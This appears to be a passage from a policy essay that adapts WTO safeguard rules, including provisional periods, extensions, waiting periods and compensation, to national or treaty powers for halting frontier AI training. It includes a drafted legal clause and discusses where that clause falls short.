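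A national law allowing a halt to AI training is closer to the WTO safeguard system. Companies are normally free to train what they like, a halt is an exception to that freedom, and a time limit protects them from a government that wants to keep its emergency powers.

A different body would also decide whether to extend a training halt. A state extends its own safeguard, and the foreign exporters it hurts can't vote there. An agency extending a training halt would face domestic companies that can sue it and lobby the politicians who set its budget. It might give in too easily, or be too cautious because it would be blamed for an accident. Under a treaty, the voting rule could decide the outcome regardless of the evidence. If every party must agree to an extension, the one with the most chips can end the halt by refusing, while a rule requiring unanimity to end the halt would let a country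 that profits from it keep it going.

Finke tries to avoid both problems. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the restriction by two years or end it. He also suggests that the consent of some signatories might be enough.

The waiting period would be the worst of the safeguard limits to copy for AI training. OpenAI's general pause in September 2026 came weeks after its pause of some reinforcement learning. If a government had imposed both pauses under the safeguard rules, Article 7.5 would have barred the second one for two years. Even the exception for short measures would have required a year between the starts of the two pauses. A new danger can appear weeks after the last one, and the waiting period would stop a government that had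 just lifted a halt from imposing another.

Enforcement would also have to be faster, because a treaty that relied on WTO-style enforcement could collapse before its first ruling. WTO panels have reported as late as 45 months after a safeguard took effect, whereas in Gan's example the whole agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

### Which features transfer

| Safeguard feature | For AI training | Reason |
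|---|---|---|
| Provisional period | Transfers | An agency may have to act before it can finish an assessment |
| Extension test | Needs changing | It must allow for serious but uncertain risks, and slow safety research must not end the halt |
| Loosening | Needs changing | A compute ceiling already loosens by itself; deliberate steps should depend on evidence |
| Mid-term review | Transfers, with shorter intervals | At sixfold a year, a ceiling is 36 times looser after two years |
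| Eight-year cap | Needs changing | It can limit how long an agency acts alone, but the danger may last longer |
| Waiting period | Does not transfer | A second danger may follow soon after the first |
| Compensation | Needs changing | The losers are different, and responses to cheating cannot wait three years |

Of the safeguard limits, the provisional period suits AI training best. An agency that had just learned of a dangerous capability could act on a preliminary finding based on clear evidence, then complete a full assessment within 200 days. Companies would lose the useful protection of a refund, however, because the agency could not give back half a year of research.

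It is unclear who would be owed compensation for a national training halt, since the halt breaks no promise to other countries comparable to a bound tariff. A treaty might still need to provide compensation, because countries without leading AI companies would also give up benefits by joining. Access to existing models could be a fair exchange.

Gradual steps would be most useful when a halt ends. After a four-year halt, with 256 times as much compute and algorithms 1,296 times more efficient, a developer could in principle increase effective compute more than 330,000-fold in a single leap. A ceiling that rose in stages would let people study each generation of models before the next.

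Another rule worth borrowing is in Article 5.1, which normally bars a safeguard quota from pushing imports below their average over the last three representative years. An AI agency could start with a ceiling near the size of recent training runs, and stop training altogether only if it could show that the ceiling was not enough. Companies would then keep working at scales where they had some experience of controlling the models.

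### An adapted clause

A clause for a national law might read:

> 1. The agency may halt or limit frontier training for up to 200 days on clear evidence that continuing could cause severe and irreversible harm. It must publish the evidence, or a summary if publishing it in full would be dangerous.
> 2. After a full assessment, the agency may extend the restriction by up to one year at a time. Each extension requires a new assessment based on recent evidence.
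> 3. Information that a developer withholds without good reason may not count in that developer's favour.
> 4. The agency must reset any compute limit every six months to keep the permitted capability constant. It must raise the limit in steps as developers show that they can control more capable models.
> 5. The restriction ends after four years unless the legislature votes to continue it. If the legislature has not voted by then, the restriction continues for another 90 days.
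> 6. The agency may impose a new restriction at any time if new evidence meets the test in paragraph 1.

Paragraph 3 adapts a safeguard rule that lets an authority disregard information if a party claims confidentiality without good reason and refuses to provide even a summary. The 90 days in paragraph 5 are meant to prevent an accidental lapse like the one in India's steel duty.

One weakness of the clause is that resetting the compute limit requires an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the true rate could be anywhere from zero to fiftyfold a year, the right cut every six months could be anywhere from none to sevenfold. Companies would challenge whatever number the agency chose, and they would hold most of the data needed to check it.

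Publishing the evidence for a restriction could itself do harm. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors, and evidence that a training method is dangerously effective also gives other developers a reason to try it. The agency would often have to choose between explaining its decision and keeping the method secret, and a court reviewing that decision would have the same problem.

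Companies that wanted to resume training would lobby over the four-year vote. They could buy chips in advance and argue that the hardware was standing idle. A legislature could also renew the restriction routinely, as governments did with the textile arrangements.

A national clause also binds only one country. In Gan's scenario, if the leader stops and its rival carries on, the leader's six-month lead lasts about a year, because the rival has less and less left to copy. On those assumptions, a government could use the 200 days and perhaps one short extension before it needed other countries to join.

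Paragraph 6 reopens the loophole that the waiting period closes in trade law. An agency that lost the vote could announce new evidence the next day and impose another 200 days of restrictions. The law could require a court to confirm within a few weeks that the evidence was new, but judges would be reluctant to overrule an agency that warned of a catastrophe.
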